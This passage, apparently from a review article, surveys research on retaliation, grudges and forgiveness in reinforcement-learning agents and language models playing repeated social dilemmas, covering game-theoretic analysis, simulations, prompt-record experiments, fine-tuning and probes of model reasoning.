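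Q-learning works reliably only if a given move in a given situation keeps having the same consequences on average, and a partner that is also learning keeps changing those consequences. Early in training, both players choose almost at random. With the usual payoffs, cooperating with a random partner earns 1.5 points a round on average and defecting earns 3, whatever happened in the previous round. Both players therefore start to defect more often. Once the partner mostly defects, cooperating earns about 0 and defecting about 1, so both keep defecting. Cooperating would earn more with a partner that rewarded it in later rounds, but neither player has learned to do that yet.

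Anastassacos, Hailes and Musolesi (2019), in *Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems*, report that pairs of their Q-learners learned to defect every time. They point out that defecting harms the defector partly through what the other agent learns from it. A learner can take this harm into account only if it shows up in the experience it trains on, and often it doesn't.

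### Which rules survive mutual learning

Usui and Ueda had the players take turns learning, so that neither learned against an opponent who was also changing. Player 1 learns the best reply to player 2's fixed rule, then player 2 learns the best reply to player 1's new rule, and so on. Usui and Ueda looked for rules at which this process can stop with both players using the same rule. Of the 16 deterministic memory-one rules (which they define without a first move), only three qualify over a range of discount factors: always defect, grim trigger, and win-stay, lose-shift.

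With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the one-round punishment in win-stay, lose-shift is too weak to deter defection, so grim trigger is the only cooperative rule left. The table, calculated with Usui and Ueda's method for these payoffs at δ = 0.9, shows what a learner would learn against each rule and what the partner would then learn in reply.

| Partner's rule | Learner's best reply | Partner's best reply to that |
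|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | Always cooperate | Always defect |
| Always cooperate | Always defect | Always defect |
| Forgiver | Always defect | Always defect |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | Always defect | Always defect |
| Grim trigger | Grim trigger | Grim trigger |

Tit-for-tat fails when both players are learning. A player facing tit-for-tat learns to cooperate unconditionally, and the player using tit-for-tat then learns to defect.

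### Why tit-for-tat is not the best reply to itself

Suppose both players use tit-for-tat, and the partner has just defected while the agent cooperated. The partner is about to copy the agent's cooperation. If the agent punishes, as tit-for-tat requires, it earns 5. In the next round the partner copies that defection while the agent copies the partner's cooperation, so the agent gets 0. The two keep alternating, and the agent's total is

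5 + 0 + 5δ² + 0 + 5δ⁴ + … = 5/(1−δ²).

If the agent forgives instead, both players cooperate from then on and the agent's total is 3/(1−δ). Because 1−δ² equals (1−δ)(1+δ), forgiving earns more when 3(1+δ) > 5, which means δ > 2/3.

When δ is below 2/3, punishing does pay, but the agent should then also defect after a round of mutual cooperation, when tit-for-tat requires it to cooperate. In both situations the partner is about to cooperate and will respond identically to the agent's move, so the agent faces the same choice between 5/(1−δ²) and 3/(1−δ). Defecting in one situation and cooperating in the other can both be optimal only at δ = 2/3, where the agent is indifferent. Even then, tit-for-tat isn't optimal, because a similar conflict arises when the partner is about to defect, and there the agent is indifferent only at δ = 1/4. Usui and Ueda find that the two values coincide only if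 T + S = R + P, which the usual payoffs don't satisfy.

This is consistent with the earlier result that tit-for-tat deters defection when δ is at least 2/3. Two tit-for-tat players who never make mistakes have no reason to change their moves. But a Q-learner also estimates the value of each move in situations that never arise while both players cooperate, and in some of those tit-for-tat prescribes a bad move.

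### The kind of grudge that learning favours

The same reasoning explains the form of the surviving cooperative rules. Against a partner with a memory-one rule, the previous round matters to the agent only because it determines what the partner does next. If cooperating is the best reply after mutual cooperation, it is also the best reply whenever the partner is about to cooperate. When the partner is about to defect, the best reply is to defect, because a rule that cooperated then too would never punish anything.

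After one player has exploited the other, two players with the same rule must therefore either both cooperate or both defect. If both cooperated, the offender would keep its gain and lose nothing, so in equilibrium both defect. The offender takes part in its own punishment, as the undercutting seller did in the pricing simulations. The rules can differ only in what they do after mutual defection, where grim trigger keeps defecting and win-stay, lose-shift returns to cooperation.

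Both cooperative rules that survive mutual learning, grim trigger and win-stay, lose-shift, therefore respond with something like a grudge to a partner who goes straight back to cooperating after defecting. With the usual payoffs, only grim trigger survives, so the grudge is permanent. If T is 4 instead of 5, win-stay, lose-shift can also survive. Its grudge is milder, and a partner can end it by defecting for a round.

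Longer memory doesn't remove these rules. *Memory-two strategies forming symmetric mutual reinforcement learning equilibrium in repeated prisoners' dilemma* (Ueda, 2021) proves that an equilibrium between rules with shorter memories remains one when both learners can remember more rounds. There are 65,536 deterministic rules for choosing a move from the previous two rounds, so learners with a longer memory could settle on many more rules, but grim trigger is still one of them.

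How a learner explores can also favour a grudge. Usui and Ueda found that the estimated value of cooperating after being exploited converged slowly, because the learner rarely tried it once it preferred defection. This did no harm against grim trigger, since forgiving is worth 9 and defecting 10 with their payoffs and γ = 0.9. But if a partner would have responded well to forgiveness, a learner that rarely tries it could underestimate its value for a long time.

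### When both agents learn at once

Learning can stop at an equilibrium, but learners may never reach one. Grim trigger looks particularly hard to maintain if both agents keep exploring. Suppose each agent picks a move at random 1% of the time, and so defects by accident in 0.5% of rounds. If both use the memory-one version of grim trigger, they will cooperate for about 100 rounds on average before one defects by accident and both start defecting. They return to cooperation only if both cooperate by accident in the same round, which takes about 40,000 rounds on average. If their rules stayed fixed, they would spend only about 0.25% of rounds cooperating with each other. They would experience almost nothing but mutual defection, so they would have little chance to keep learning that cooperation benefits them.

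Schaefer (2023), in *On the Emergence of Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, simulated pairs of Q-learners that learn simultaneously and remember one round. He ran 100 games of a million rounds for each of 150,000 combinations of payoffs, discount factors and learning settings. Cooperation emerged in part of this range, so independent learning does not always lead to mutual defection. In most cooperative pairs, both agents always cooperated, both played win-stay lose-shift, or both alternated between mutual cooperation and mutual defection.

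Tit-for-tat is missing from that list, as we would expect from Usui and Ueda's analysis. But the list includes unconditional cooperation, which their analysis rules out as an equilibrium, so agents that learn simultaneously can settle on strategies that agents taking turns to learn would not. Schaefer doesn't claim to have a theory of why these pairs emerge.

The simulations do suggest when cooperation is likely. Cooperation can be unlikely even when δ exceeds grim trigger's threshold, because that threshold ignores S, the payoff for being exploited. Suppose a player must choose between grim trigger and always defecting, without knowing which of the two its partner uses. With the usual payoffs and δ = 0.9, grim trigger is the better choice if the partner has at least a 6% chance of using it too. At δ = 0.6 the chance has to be at least 50%, even though grim trigger is still an equilibrium.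 Economists use this percentage to predict when people will cooperate. Schaefer's measure also accounts for how strongly the game pulls players towards cooperation and towards defection, and it predicted the Q-learners' behaviour better.

Schaefer counts a pair as cooperative only if it can leave mutual defection, which excludes two grim-trigger players by definition, so the cooperation rates don't measure how often learners acquire a permanent grudge. Schaefer also reports no equally clear pattern when unforgiving rules were included.

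### Aggression when resources are scarce

Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, studied games in which agents have to learn how to cooperate or do harm over many steps, unlike the prisoner's dilemma, where defecting takes no skill. In their Gathering game, two agents earn one point for each apple they collect. Each can also fire a beam, and an agent hit twice leaves the game for a fixed time. Hitting the other agent earns no points, but the agent that remains can collect apples without competition.

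Leibo and colleagues varied how quickly apples grew back and how long an agent stayed out of the game after being hit. After 40 million steps of training, agents fired more often if apples were scarce or removals were long. They mostly left each other alone where apples were plentiful. Leibo and colleagues then matched aggressive agents against peaceful ones and averaged the scores. Most of the cases that counted as social dilemmas had average scores with the structure of a prisoner's dilemma.

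Agents that gave more weight to future rewards were more aggressive, because firing takes time now and yields extra apples later. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, patience favors cooperation. Larger neural networks also made the agents more aggressive. Leibo and colleagues' explanation is that aiming at a moving rival is harder than collecting apples. In their second game, where two wolves earn more by catching prey together, cooperation was the harder skill, and larger networks made the agents more cooperative.

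These results show aggression but don't establish retaliation. Leibo and colleagues measured how often agents fired, without separating shots that answered an attack from shots that started one. When two aggressive agents met, they typically took turns removing each other. Two agents that both wanted the apples and never reacted to being hit would produce much the same pattern, so it need not be revenge. The networks also had no memory and chose each action from the current view of the map, so an agent could hardly have held a grudge over an earlier attack. To check for retaliation, a tester could stop training the agents, force one of them to fire, and compare the other's later shots with those in a game without the forced attack.

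### Retaliation among agents that choose their partners

Anastassacos and colleagues let every agent choose a partner in each round after seeing every other agent's last move. The chosen agent could not refuse. The payoffs were 4, 3, 1 and 0, and agents earned nothing for choosing a partner. With random matching, the agents learned to defect and never learned to cooperate. With partner selection, they went through four phases.

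At first, agents chose partners more or less at random and learned to defect. By about episode 2,500, they had learned to choose partners who had just cooperated, and they exploited those partners. This preference made cooperation more rewarding than before, because cooperators were chosen more often and so played more games. From about episode 5,000, agents began to defect against partners who had defected, and exploitation fell steeply. Mutual cooperation became the most common outcome at about episode 10,000, by which time 90% of chosen partners had cooperated in their last game. After about 15,000 episodes, most agents were playing something like tit-for-tat.

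An agent facing a known defector can expect another defection, so defecting in return earns it 1 instead of 0. Anastassacos and colleagues therefore describe tit-for-tat as the best response as long as some agents always defect. On this account, retaliation began as self-protection and reduced exploitation across the whole group as a side effect.

Retaliating also made an agent less likely to be chosen by others. After it punished a defector, its own last move was a defection, and the others could not see that the partner had deserved it. Unconditional cooperators avoided this problem while benefiting from the punishment that others carried out, and they earned the most in the third phase.

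According to Usui and Ueda's analysis, tit-for-tat can't be a stable result of mutual learning between two fixed partners. The agents here differed in that cooperating also brought them more games. Each agent saw only its partner's last move when choosing its own, so it could learn only four rules: always cooperate, always defect, copy that move or do the opposite. Grim trigger and win-stay, lose-shift were unavailable because both require an agent to know its own last move. This limit may also help explain why the pairs without partner selection always defected, since always defect was the only one of Usui and Ueda's three stable rules they could learn.

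For the same reason, the study can't show whether partner selection makes agents forgiving. One cooperative move erased a defector's record, so no agent could have held a longer grudge even if it had been profitable. The partner's last move might also have been against someone else, so an agent could "retaliate" against a partner it had never met. That is closer to responding to a reputation than to retaliating for harm it had suffered itself.

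With more exploration, the group passed through the phases faster but cooperated less in the end. With too little, the agents failed to reach cooperation even when they trained for twice as many episodes.

### Learning to pay for punishment

In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent punishes by defecting, which is also the selfish move. *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation* (Dasgupta and Musolesi, 2023) separated punishment from defection by letting agents give up some reward after each round to punish someone. Either the two players decided whether to punish each other (direct punishment), or agents outside the pair decided whether to punish them (third-party punishment). Groups of five agents played 2,000 episodes of ten rounds, and the researchers repeated each experiment 20 times.

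An agent that punished another lost 10 points, and its target lost 3. If the target was a defector, the punisher also received a bonus. With a bonus of 7, punishing a defector meant a net loss of 3 points, and no group learned to punish or settled on cooperation. With a bonus of 12, it meant a net gain of 2, and every group came to cooperate.

Many theories of human cooperation hold that people who punish wrongdoers at a loss to themselves can recover that loss through reputation, because others prefer to deal with them. Dasgupta and Musolesi tested this idea. Punishing a defector raised an agent's public reputation by 2 points, while cooperating raised it by only 1, and in some groups agents chose their partners by reputation. Reputation still wasn't enough to make the agents punish at a loss. They learned to do so only when the designers rewarded them for it, and the designers had also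 decided who deserved punishment.

With the larger bonus, the forms of punishment had different effects.

| Form of punishment | Cooperation at the end | Total reward at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | Lowest | Highest |
| Third-party | Higher | Lower |
| Both | Highest, and reached soonest | Lowest |

In groups with direct punishment, agents often punished cooperators until about episode 140. They then learned that punishing defectors increased their rewards, and they had plenty of practice because defectors were common. Cooperation rose rapidly at about episode 350. As defectors became rare, punishment fell to the lowest level of any group.

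Groups with third-party punishment cooperated sooner but never stopped punishing cooperators. Dasgupta and Musolesi suggest that defectors disappeared before all the agents had learned whom to punish. This hurt the group badly because punishing a cooperator lowers its total payoff by 13 points, whereas punishing a defector lowers it by only 1 once the bonus is included. Some of the remaining punishment may also have been accidental, because the agents kept making at least 20% of their punishment decisions at random. But the same was true of agents using direct punishment, so randomness can't easily explain the difference between the groups.

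These agents couldn't hold a grudge when deciding whether to punish, either, because they saw only the two moves from the game they were judging. They could learn to punish an offence but not to keep punishing the offender afterwards.

### Punishment written into the rules

In some studies the agents never decide whether to punish. Zhao, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of cooperation under punishment*, placed 10,000 Q-learners on a grid, each playing the prisoner's dilemma with its four neighbours. The agents chose only whether to cooperate or defect. The program then made each cooperator punish its defecting neighbours with a fixed 20% probability, subtracting c from the cooperator's payoff and p from each defector's.

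Agents earned 1 point each for mutual cooperation and 0 for mutual defection. An agent that exploited a neighbour earned 1.1, and the neighbour lost 0.1. Without punishment, about 47% of the agents cooperated. As the penalty increased, cooperation rose smoothly if punishers lost few points by punishing, but jumped abruptly if they lost many. When punishing took 0.4 points from the punisher, cooperation died out with a penalty of 0.62 and became widespread with a penalty of 0.63.

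Below the jump, the group did worse than it would have without punishment. An agent could avoid the cost of punishing only by defecting, so the rule discouraged cooperation as well as defection. At a cost of 0.4, a cooperator expected to lose another 0.08 points for each defecting neighbour, on top of the 0.1 it lost by being exploited. If the agents had been free to cooperate without punishing, they might have learned to do that, which was the problem in Dasgupta and Musolesi's groups with the smaller bonus.

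Cooperation also depended on the group's history. When Zhao and colleagues raised the cost step by step and then lowered it again, the level of cooperation at a given cost differed between the rise and the fall. Near the jump in cooperation, two runs with identical settings could end in opposite ways. Small clusters of cooperators formed, grew and merged in one run, but died out in the other, leaving almost everyone defecting.

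These results show how learners respond to being fined, but the fines are not evidence of the agents' dispositions. The agents would have no learned tendency to impose fines in a game without the punishment rule. They instead learned when to cooperate. In a run that Zhao and colleagues examined in detail, the agents came to prefer cooperation if at least two of the five agents in their neighbourhood, counting themselves, had cooperated in the previous round, and defection otherwise.

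Zhao and colleagues call this refusal to cooperate in a hostile neighbourhood a kind of punishment. Unlike the fines, it was learned. The rule is also tolerant, since an agent that had cooperated along with its four neighbours would keep cooperating even if three of them defected. But once it did defect, it would defect against all four neighbours, including any that had cooperated.

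## Separating a trained disposition from calculation in the prompt

A frozen Q-learner only looks up moves in its table, so any retaliation must come from training. A language model can also reason about the partner described in its prompt, so its retaliation may come from a trained disposition or from calculation. Pal and colleagues changed the payoffs and the stopping probability and found mixed evidence about which it was. A tester can also change the record, remove the written reasoning, or read and alter the model's internal state.

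### What each explanation predicts

| What the tester changes | If the retaliation is a disposition | If it is a calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Adds older rounds to the record | Same move, unless the rule uses those rounds | Different move, if the added rounds are evidence about the partner |
| Removes the written reasoning | Same move | Worse or different move, unless the model can calculate without writing |
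| Alters an internal estimate of who the partner is | Same move | The move changes with the estimate |

A fall in cooperation when agents see a longer record doesn't by itself show calculation, because a fixed rule can depend on everything in the record. Suppose an agent cooperates if the record shows no defection and otherwise tosses a coin. If the record covers the last h rounds, two copies of this agent return to full cooperation after a slip only once they have both cooperated h times in a row. Until then, each round has a one-in-four chance of mutual cooperation, so recovery takes (4ʰ − 1)/0.75 rounds on average. That is 20 rounds if the agents see two rounds and 1,364 if they see five, so cooperation would collapse as the record grew even though the rule stayed the same.

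### Showing the model more of the past

In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test of this kind. They tested seven open-weight models in four games, running each setting three times. Copies of the same model played each other for up to 500 rounds, and the number of past rounds shown in the prompt varied from 0 to 80. The researchers told the models that there was a 99% chance of another round, that the goal was to maximize their long-run total, and that they should reason briefly before each move.

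The prisoner's dilemma had payoffs of 300, 200, 100 and 0. In the public goods game, three players each kept a point or put it into a pool, which grew by half and was then split equally. In the traveller's dilemma, two players each claimed between 2 and 5 points. Both received the lower claim, but the lower claimant gained 2 points and the other lost 2. Cooperating meant claiming 5. In the trust game, players received 10 each for mutual cooperation and 4 each for mutual defection. Defecting on a cooperator earned 20 in one role but 6 in the other, so only one player could gain by it.

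The table gives the percentage of cooperative moves in two of the games.

| Model | Prisoner's dilemma, 2 rounds shown | Prisoner's dilemma, 80 shown | Trust game, 2 shown | Trust game, 80 shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 100.0 | 100.0 | 51.2 | 9.5 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 92.1 | 20.6 | 28.7 | 3.4 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 100.0 | 100.0 | 92.7 | 7.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100.0 | 100.0 | 50.8 | 6.9 |
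| Llama-4-Scout-17B | 100.0 | 100.0 | 45.0 | 2.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 96.9 | 85.3 | 37.8 | 34.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 100.0 | 100.0 | 98.0 | 98.3 |

Liu and colleagues classify 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game as "cursed", meaning that cooperation fell as the record grew, and the other 10 as immune. The count is rough, since it includes Mistral's trust game, where cooperation fell by only three points, and leaves out Qwen's, where cooperation dipped to 90% at ten rounds, below their 95% standard for immunity.

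We can't infer anything about forgiveness from the five models that stayed at 100% cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. Neither copy defected, so a longer record only added rounds of mutual cooperation, and two grim-trigger players would have produced the same result.

In that game, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 99% of the time when it could see one past round, 85% with three and 36% with five. A memory-one rule, which depends only on the last round, would have given the same rate throughout, so GPT-OSS-20B wasn't following one. But the coin-tossing agent's cooperation would also have dropped sharply over that range.

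These games also don't show a grudge, meaning defection that continues after the partner resumes cooperating, because in most of them the partner never did. In the public goods game with 20 rounds in view, GPT-OSS-20B wrote that it would switch to cooperation only if both opponents cooperated together. That is a sensible precaution against exploitation, but three copies that all take it will wait for each other indefinitely.

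### Pairing short and long memories

To see which player was responsible, Liu and colleagues ran the trust game between an agent that saw only the latest two rounds and a copy of it that saw 80. In all five models tested, the agent with the longer record cooperated less. With Llama 4 Scout, the long-memory agent cooperated 4% of the time and the short-memory agent 32%. With Mistral, the rates were 31% and 41%. Both agents played the same games and saw the same latest two rounds, so the older rounds are the natural explanation. But the short-memory agent was Player 1 in every reported pair, and the two roles have different payoffs. Some of the gap could come from the role, and swapping the players would show how much.

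The public goods game has no roles. When one short-memory GPT-OSS-20B agent played with two long-memory copies, it cooperated 38% of the time and the long-memory copies cooperated 5% of the time. The rates were 71% and 49% for Mistral, and 64% and 59% for Gemma. They were nearly equal for both Llama models.

Liu and colleagues call the long-memory agents "grudge-holders" and conclude that even one of them spreads distrust through a group. But with Llama 4 Scout, mixed groups cooperated in about 90% of moves, compared with 83% in groups where every agent had a short memory. The label also goes beyond the evidence. In the trust game, the short-memory partners cooperated in only 22% to 41% of rounds, so the long-memory agents were mostly facing a partner who was defecting too.

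### Replacing the record with a friendlier one

A longer record adds old defections, but it also lengthens the prompt, and language models sometimes handle long prompts badly. To separate these effects, Liu and colleagues kept 80 rounds in the trust-game prompt but replaced all except the latest few with invented rounds of mutual cooperation. The table compares their results with those for a prompt that showed only two real rounds.

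| Model | 2 real rounds only | 78 invented cooperative rounds and 2 real | 80 real rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 51.2 | 84.0 | 9.5 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 28.7 | 36.3 | 3.4 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 50.8 | 97.4 | 6.9 |
| Llama-4-Scout-17B | 45.0 | 87.9 | 2.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 37.8 | 45.4 | 34.8 |

The length of the prompt can't be the main cause, since cooperation recovered without any change in length. Cooperation rose above the level in the first column for all five models, and to almost twice that level for both Llamas. If the old defections had been the only problem, removing them should only have restored the first-column level, so the invented cooperation had an effect of its own.

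A calculating agent would respond like this, because a defection after 78 friendly rounds looks like a mistake. So would a model that was only continuing the pattern in its prompt. Language models learn by predicting how text continues, and a page of cooperative moves makes another one likely. Liu and colleagues suspect that something similar happens with defections. In one public goods game, GPT-OSS-20B's entire reasoning for round 500 was a copy of the previous round's result, and it then defected again. A tester could tell calculation from copying by keeping the invented record and changing the payoffs so that cooperation is no longer the better strategy, which would lead a calculating agent to stop cooperating.

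Liu and colleagues also tried an invented record that mixed cooperative rounds with defections, this time in the traveller's dilemma. With two real rounds left in view, GPT-OSS-20B's cooperation was 42% after a purely cooperative record and 3% after the mixed one. Mistral's was 52% and 29%. Both Llamas stayed at about 100%, but this may not show that defections don't affect their cooperation, because the mixture followed the proportions found in actual play. If Liu and colleagues took those proportions from each model's own games, the Llamas' mixed records contained hardly any defections.

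### Taking away the written reasoning

Liu and colleagues repeated their main experiment but told the models to output only the move, without reasoning. When the models could see 80 rounds, cooperation was higher without reasoning in 17 of the 28 combinations, lower in 4 and the same in 7, though some differences were small compared with the variation between runs. The largest difference was in the trust game, where Llama 3.3 cooperated 100% of the time without reasoning and 6.9% with it.

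Without reasoning, Llama 3.3 never defected in those games, so there was nothing to retaliate against. The games therefore don't show that it retaliates only when it reasons. Reasoning may have led to the first defection without changing how the model responds to one. In Pal and colleagues' first experiment, Llama 3.3 usually retaliated even without written reasoning. Comparing its retaliation with and without reasoning would require forcing the same defection in both conditions.

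Cooperation can also collapse without reasoning. Llama 4 Scout, which isn't a reasoning model, was told to output only its move in the trust game, and its cooperation rate fell from 43% to 10% as the record of past rounds grew. Under the same instruction in the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-OSS-20B's rate fell from 96.8% to 25.3% as the record grew from 2 rounds to 80. GPT-OSS-20B is a reasoning model, though, and may still have reasoned before giving its move.

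Anomalies in the three-round values make these results less reliable. Without reasoning, Gemma's cooperation in the public goods game was 79% with three rounds in view and 0% at every other length. Several other models' three-round values are also out of line with the neighbouring values and close to the same models' results with reasoning. The three-round column may include some runs with reasoning.

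In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) made the comparison in single-round games, with 100 trials of each. They had GPT-4o play a public goods game either directly or after working through a series of steps. It cooperated in 96% of trials when it answered directly and in 33% after 15 steps. Asking it to reconsider its first answer also cut cooperation by more than half. The weights were the same in every condition, so GPT-4o's generosity was not a disposition in the strict sense. However, the steps were not neutral, since GPT-4o wrote them itself and one set ended with an instruction to ensure self-interest.

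Li and Shirado then compared four models with reasoning counterparts from the same companies. The table includes two of their punishment games, one for direct (second-party) and one for third-party punishment. In both, punishing lowered the punisher's payoff.

| Without reasoning → with reasoning | Cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma | Second-party punishment | Third-party punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
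| GPT-4o → o1 | 95 → 16 | 13 → 4 | 98 → 59 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash → Flash Thinking | 96 → 3 | 100 → 74 | 100 → 81 |
| DeepSeek-V3 → R1 | 3 → 0 | 90 → 79 | 95 → 100 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet → extended thinking | 100 → 96 | Lower | Higher |

When there is no later round, paying to punish someone earns nothing back, so a selfish player who calculates correctly would neither cooperate nor punish. Reasoning lowered cooperation in every model family, but Gemini still punished in most trials, and DeepSeek-R1 punished every third-party offence. Reasoning seems to have weakened the habit of punishing in some models without removing it, and to have given others new grounds for punishing.

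In a ten-round public goods game, groups of four GPT-4o players earned about 3,930 points on average, and groups of four o1 players about 740. GPT-4o cooperated less and less when it shared a group with o1, as a retaliating player would. But o1 cooperated more in the same groups, so both models may just have been moving towards what the other players did. Liu and colleagues cite a similar finding from *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Piedrahita and colleagues, 2025), that reasoning models became free-riders in public goods games.

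Li and Shirado tested only models from 2024 or early 2025, and their result doesn't extend to every later model. In Pal and colleagues' repeated game, GPT-5 at high reasoning effort always cooperated in the first round. The wording of the prompt can matter as much as reasoning does. GPT-4o cooperated in 95 of Li and Shirado's 100 single-round games but always defected when Pal and colleagues told it that there would be no further interaction.

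Written reasoning sometimes contains a plan that the tester can check. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) quotes a reasoning model that, mid-game, defected in response to a defection and wrote that it would return to cooperation in round 3 if its partner switched to cooperation in the current round. The tester can check this conditional promise to forgive by having the partner switch and seeing whether the model returns to cooperation.

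### What the forward-looking fine-tuning taught

Liu and colleagues counted how often models used forward-looking terms such as "long-term" and "mutual benefit" and wary ones such as "risk" and "retaliate". With 80 rounds in view, forward-looking terms made up 50% of the total in the immune combinations, where cooperation survived, and 34% in the cursed ones. Wary language hardly increased as records got longer. In GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning, words about threat and betrayal went from 14 to 13 per thousand, while words about cooperation fell from 36 to 15. This doesn't look like growing vindictiveness, but the direction of cause is unclear, because a model in a long run of mutual cooperation will naturally write about cooperation.

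They tested the direction by fine-tuning a model. They collected reasoning from six models playing the public goods game, had Llama 3.3 score it for forward-looking content, and kept 1,843 examples after further filtering. They then fine-tuned Mistral-7B, which had shown some decline in every game, on 1,751 of these examples.

| Game, with 80 rounds shown | Mistral-7B before | After fine-tuning |
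|---|---|---|
| Public goods (the training game) | 50.3 | 99.9 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 85.3 | 100.0 |
| Traveller's dilemma | 16.6 | 95.9 |
| Trust game | 34.8 | 100.0 |

The change carried over to three games not in the training data, and scores on tests of general knowledge, mathematics and coding stayed about the same. The fine-tuned model cooperated in more than 90% of moves at every record length from 2 to 80, except in the traveller's dilemma.

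It is much less clear that Mistral learned to forgive. Liu and colleagues selected the training examples for their style of reasoning, regardless of the final move, but 98% of the selected examples ended in cooperation. A model trained on them could learn to think ahead, or it could learn that this sort of game calls for cooperation. All the reported tests paired the fine-tuned model with copies of itself. In the prisoner's dilemma, the copies cooperated almost every time, so they had almost no defections to forgive. Two unconditional cooperators or two grim-trigger players would have scored the same.

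Liu and colleagues argue that the transfer to other games makes simple memorisation unlikely. The best evidence comes from the traveller's dilemma, where A0, the label for cooperation in the training game, stands for the lowest and least cooperative claim. The fine-tuned model mostly chose the highest claim, A3, so it can't just have learned to write "A0". In the trust game, however, A0 does mean cooperation. For the prisoner's dilemma, the paper's main text labels the options A and B, but its appendix labels them A0 and A1. The training was also least reliable in the traveller's dilemma, where between 12% and 25% of runs collapsed into a race to undercut at some record lengths.

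Two short games would settle whether an agent cooperates unconditionally or reasons about the long run. A forgiving agent and an unconditional cooperator may look alike when a partner defects once and then cooperates. But if the partner always defects, an unconditional cooperator would keep earning 0, while an agent that reasons about the long run should stop cooperating.

### Following the model's view of its partner

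A model's written reasoning can misrepresent how it reached a decision, and comparing its moves with and without that reasoning doesn't show which part of the reasoning mattered. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube, 2026) followed the decision as it formed in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, an open-weight reasoning model with 14 billion parameters. The model played 250 games of 30 rounds, 50 against each of five scripted strategies: always cooperate, always defect, random, tit-for-tat and grim trigger. The payoffs were 5, 3, 1 and 0. The prompt showed the last ten rounds and gave a 70% chance that the game would continue.

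They split the model's reasoning in each round into sentences. After every sentence, they cut the reasoning short and made the model answer a multiple-choice question about either which of the five types the partner was (the belief probe) or what its own next move would be (the action probe). They read the probability the model gave each possible answer, which produced two curves showing how its view of the partner and its intended move changed as it reasoned.

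For most partners, reasoning helped. The probability of the best move against a constant defector rose from 0.342 before reasoning to 0.936 after it. Against tit-for-tat it fell from 0.713 to 0.352. Restating the figures as the probability of cooperating makes it easier to see why. (Grim trigger is left out because the best move against it depends on whether the model has already defected.)

| Partner | Correctly identified before reasoning | Correctly identified after | Probability of cooperating before | Probability of cooperating after |
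|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 0.017 | 0.878 | 0.729 | 0.167 |
| Always defects | 0.906 | 0.960 | 0.658 | 0.064 |
| Random | 0.000 | 0.261 | 0.680 | 0.132 |
| Tit-for-tat | 0.493 | 0.514 | 0.713 | 0.352 |

Before reasoning, the model leaned towards cooperation by almost the same amount whoever its partner was. Its good score against tit-for-tat therefore owed little to recognising that strategy. This initial lean looks something like a disposition to cooperate. Reasoning then moved the model towards defection against all four partners, which was a mistake only against tit-for-tat.

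The move depended partly on the model's view of its partner. When the model correctly identified tit-for-tat, it tended to cooperate, and changes on the belief probe predicted later changes on the action probe better than the reverse. It usually settled on its move only in the last 2% of the reasoning. A fixed rule of answering defection with defection would not require the model to form a view of its partner first. But the model recognised the random partner only about a quarter of the time and still gave defection a probability of 0.87, so it appears to defect when in doubt.

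### How the model lost the right answer

In the tit-for-tat rounds where the model ended up wrong about its partner's strategy, it had held the correct view at some earlier point in 94.6% of cases. But the model's first guess, before any reasoning, was tit-for-tat about half the time, so some of the correct answers it abandoned were lucky guesses.

In one round that Tirapongprasert and colleagues describe in detail, the loss was larger. The probability of tit-for-tat reached almost 1 at about the fiftieth sentence and stayed there until the sixty-seventh, where the model noticed its own defection in round 3. Over the next eight sentences, the model argued itself out of the correct view. The probability of tit-for-tat fell to zero, and the probability of defecting began to rise.

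These errors got worse as the game went on, with the average probability of defecting against tit-for-tat rising from 0.55 in the first ten rounds to 0.73 in the last ten. The partner answered each defection with another, and the visible record came to look like that of a player who always defects.

The payoffs do not justify the retaliation if the partner is playing tit-for-tat. Suppose both players defected in the last round. If the model cooperates now, it gets 0, because the partner is still copying its last defection. The partner then copies the cooperation, and both get 3 in every later round. With a 70% chance of continuing, this is worth

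0 + 0.7 × 3/(1 − 0.7) = 7 points.

If the model keeps defecting, it gets 1 point a round, which is worth 1/(1 − 0.7) = 3.33 points in total. Restoring cooperation is worth more than twice as much. But the model can do no better than 3.33 against a partner who always defects, and it thought it had such a partner, so its defections make sense.

"Misreading" is a little harsh for some of these rounds. After ten rounds of mutual defection, tit-for-tat, a constant defector and grim trigger all look identical, and the only way to tell them apart is to cooperate and see what happens. The model could have cooperated once, then defected in the next round while it waited for the partner's reply. Against a constant defector, this would have been worth 2.33 points, one less than defecting throughout. Against tit-for-tat, it would have been worth 0.7 × 5 + 0.49 × 7 = 6.93 points, because the model would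 have exploited the partner once and then restored cooperation. The test is worth running if the chance that the partner is playing tit-for-tat is above about 22%.

In the last ten rounds, the belief probe gave tit-for-tat an average probability of 0.43, well above that. But the average combines games in which the model was fairly sure its partner was playing tit-for-tat with games in which it had more or less ruled that out. Where it had ruled out tit-for-tat, the model kept defecting because it was wrong about its partner. Where its belief was in between, it kept defecting because it failed to see that finding out the partner's strategy was worth losing a point.

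### Words that the model did not write

Tirapongprasert and colleagues also looked for ideas that affected the reasoning without appearing in it. They used the Jacobian lens, which estimates how activity in a middle layer of the network would affect the words the model outputs. At each position in the reasoning, it ranks the words that the model is poised to produce. They recorded the top 20 and grouped them into families.

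In 71% of rounds, words such as "punish", "retaliate" and "vengeance" appeared on these lists even though the model wrote none of them. The figure was 74% for "exploit" and related words, and 97% for a group that included "sucker", "naive" and "vulnerable". In one game against tit-for-tat, "exploit" appeared on a list 605 tokens before the model wrote it.

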